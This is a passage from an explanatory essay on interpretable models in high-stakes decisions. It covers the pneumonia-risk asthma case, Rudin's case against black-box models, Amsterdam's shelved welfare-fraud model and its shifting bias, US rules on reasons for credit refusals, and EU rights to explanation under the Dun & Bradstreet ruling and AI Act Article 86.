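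Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They explained that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. The pattern was real, so the neural network had probably learned it too. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that kept their risk low.

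The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairs of features, trained on 46 features from the records of 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma pattern again and also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who had probably also received faster care. This time, doctors could see each term and remove it or redraw its curve. The readable model was no less accurate on this dataset, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for random forests and boosted trees and 0.84 for logistic regression.

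Deleting the asthma column before training would be a worse fix, because the model could still learn part of the pattern from other columns, such as those for breathing problems, without anyone noticing.

Doctors caught the problem only because they recognised that the rule was absurd. A readable model shows every term, but readers can object only to terms that conflict with something they already know. The rule also matched the data, since asthma patients did die less often under the care they received. It was wrong only as a guide to who needed that care, and checking the model's accuracy on held-out patients would have confirmed the rule.

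### Rudin's case, and the objections

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) makes a general argument against training an opaque model and then adding an explanation. If the explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user cannot tell which.

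She also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate when the features are meaningful. In her example, a short list of rules predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. She expects simple models to do this well often, because a large Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well, is likely to include a simple one. She argues that builders learn more about their data by working on a readable model and can use what they learn to improve the features. Input errors are also harder to notice in an opaque model, and typing errors have reportedly led to wrong parole decisions.

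Her proposal is more modest than her title suggests. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The proposal does not cover cases where the readable model performs slightly worse.

Rudin concedes that finding a good small model can take heavy computation and expert knowledge, whereas boosted trees work well with little effort. Companies also make money selling secret models, and they would have less to sell if a model were small enough to fit on an index card. These obstacles explain why readable models are rare, but they do not show that such models are worse.

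Experiments with users raise a more serious difficulty. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw a model with two features and all its weights, while others saw more features or no weights. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more often when the predictions were good. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at. The participants were members of the public, so experienced loan officers might do better. The result fits the finding that data scientists overlooked planted faults in an additive model's curves.

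Rudin's argument also depends on having features with clear meanings. A bank that scores raw payment histories has no such features until its analysts design them. Leaving out the raw histories can make the model somewhat less accurate, as it did in Nubank's tests.

The evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin for ordinary tables. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. Yet no single additive model was among the top ten methods on the TabArena benchmark in September 2026. The two findings are compatible because a ranking shows how often one method beats another, and a method can win most comparisons by a margin too small to matter to a lender. A builder can find out whether there is a trade-off on a particular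 table by training both kinds of model, which usually takes an afternoon.

### Amsterdam's fifteen features

Amsterdam followed much of this advice. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city developed a model to pick welfare applications for investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, whereas Rotterdam had used ordinary boosted trees with 315. None of the 15 features recorded gender, ethnic background or other legally protected characteristics. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems with a larger share of them, and avoid bias. It gave the reporters the code and documents they asked for without resistance.

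The model scored each application on whether it was worth investigating, and applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. Its training data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. The city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

Before using the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse, the original model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

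| Per cent | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last it made more mistakes among the Dutch people it flagged. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating. When two groups differ in this way, no imperfect model can make them equal on all these measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

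It then *reweighted* the training data, making some cases count more than others. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label. If each labelled Western case gets a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 and each labelled non-Western case gets 50/60 = 0.83, with the opposite adjustment for unlabelled cases, the weighted rate is 50 per cent in both groups. Using other columns as proxies for nationality then no longer helps the model fit the training data. When the city tested the retrained model, most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had gone, but the gap between parents and people without children had grown.

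A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse overstates its case when it argues that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. Both trade-offs did appear in Amsterdam, though.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations increased, but each was about as likely to find something as under the caseworkers' old process. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the model.

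Part of the failure probably arose because the training data contained so many positive cases that the model scored ordinary applicants too high. Raising the cutoff above 0.56 could have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse could not explain why the bias reversed. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance or a change in who applied may have contributed. The city ran the analyses itself for privacy reasons and could not reproduce all its earlier figures, though Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation.

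Because the model was readable, the city could inspect every curve and change the model, but readability did not make it accurate or fair. The curves show what the model does with each of the 15 features, but not how many Dutch women will apply next summer or whether a caseworker labelled an old file correctly. Both affect the rate of wrongful flags in each group. The city found the problem by counting results for each group, which it could also have done with an opaque model.

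### American notices of refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must relate to features the lender actually scored, and the lender must include every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see why it matters.

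The commentary describes two ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard, each comparing the applicant's points with one of the two averages in the table of Ana's points. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. Comparing with the maximum would be hard to defend in a case like Ana's, because it makes income the top reason, while income ranks low in both comparisons with the averages. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

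The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, had issued two further circulars on complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. A year later, the CFPB (2023) added that such lenders could not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample form when none of them fitted. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

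The duty to give reasons remains, because withdrawing guidance that the CFPB regards as generally non-binding, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025), could not repeal the Act or the regulation. But lenders have lost the regulator's clearest statement of how the rule applies to new models, and a future regulator or court may have to restate it.

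American law therefore requires a lender to name the features that affected its decision, but doesn't require those features to be readable, meaningful or causes of default. "Time in current job" would be an acceptable reason even if job changes only correlate with something the lender never recorded. The rule is awkward for a lender that scores applicants using an embedding, because the embedding's entries have no names to put in a letter.

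### European rights to an explanation

Ana lives in the European Union, where data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

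The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's personal data. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

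To answer the Court's question, the lender could tell Ana that with no missed payments and a full year in her new job, she would have 145 points and get the loan. No single change would be enough, since even the highest income band would bring her only to 135. The reason codes in the American notice would list missed payments and time in her job, but would not show that she needs to improve both. A lender with an opaque model can also answer the question by changing Ana's row and running the model again, so the ruling does not require a scorecard.

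Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a second right. It lets people ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right can apply where a loan officer made the final choice. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

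Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force that July, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left this article unchanged. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise concludes that the general start date still holds and that only the dates for the listed obligations change.

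It is less clear whether Ana could use the right in October 2026. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and for credit scoring they apply only from December 2, 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. An applicant could answer that legislators would have postponed the article too if they had wanted to delay the right. The Omnibus also exempts systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so an old scorecard might stay outside the Act for years. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

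Article 86 does not mention features, and the "main elements" of a decision could mean the columns that most affected it, the cutoff, or the part a human played. If courts follow the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case, a lender will have to describe how it used Ana's data in words she can follow. That will be easier if the model's columns mean something to her.
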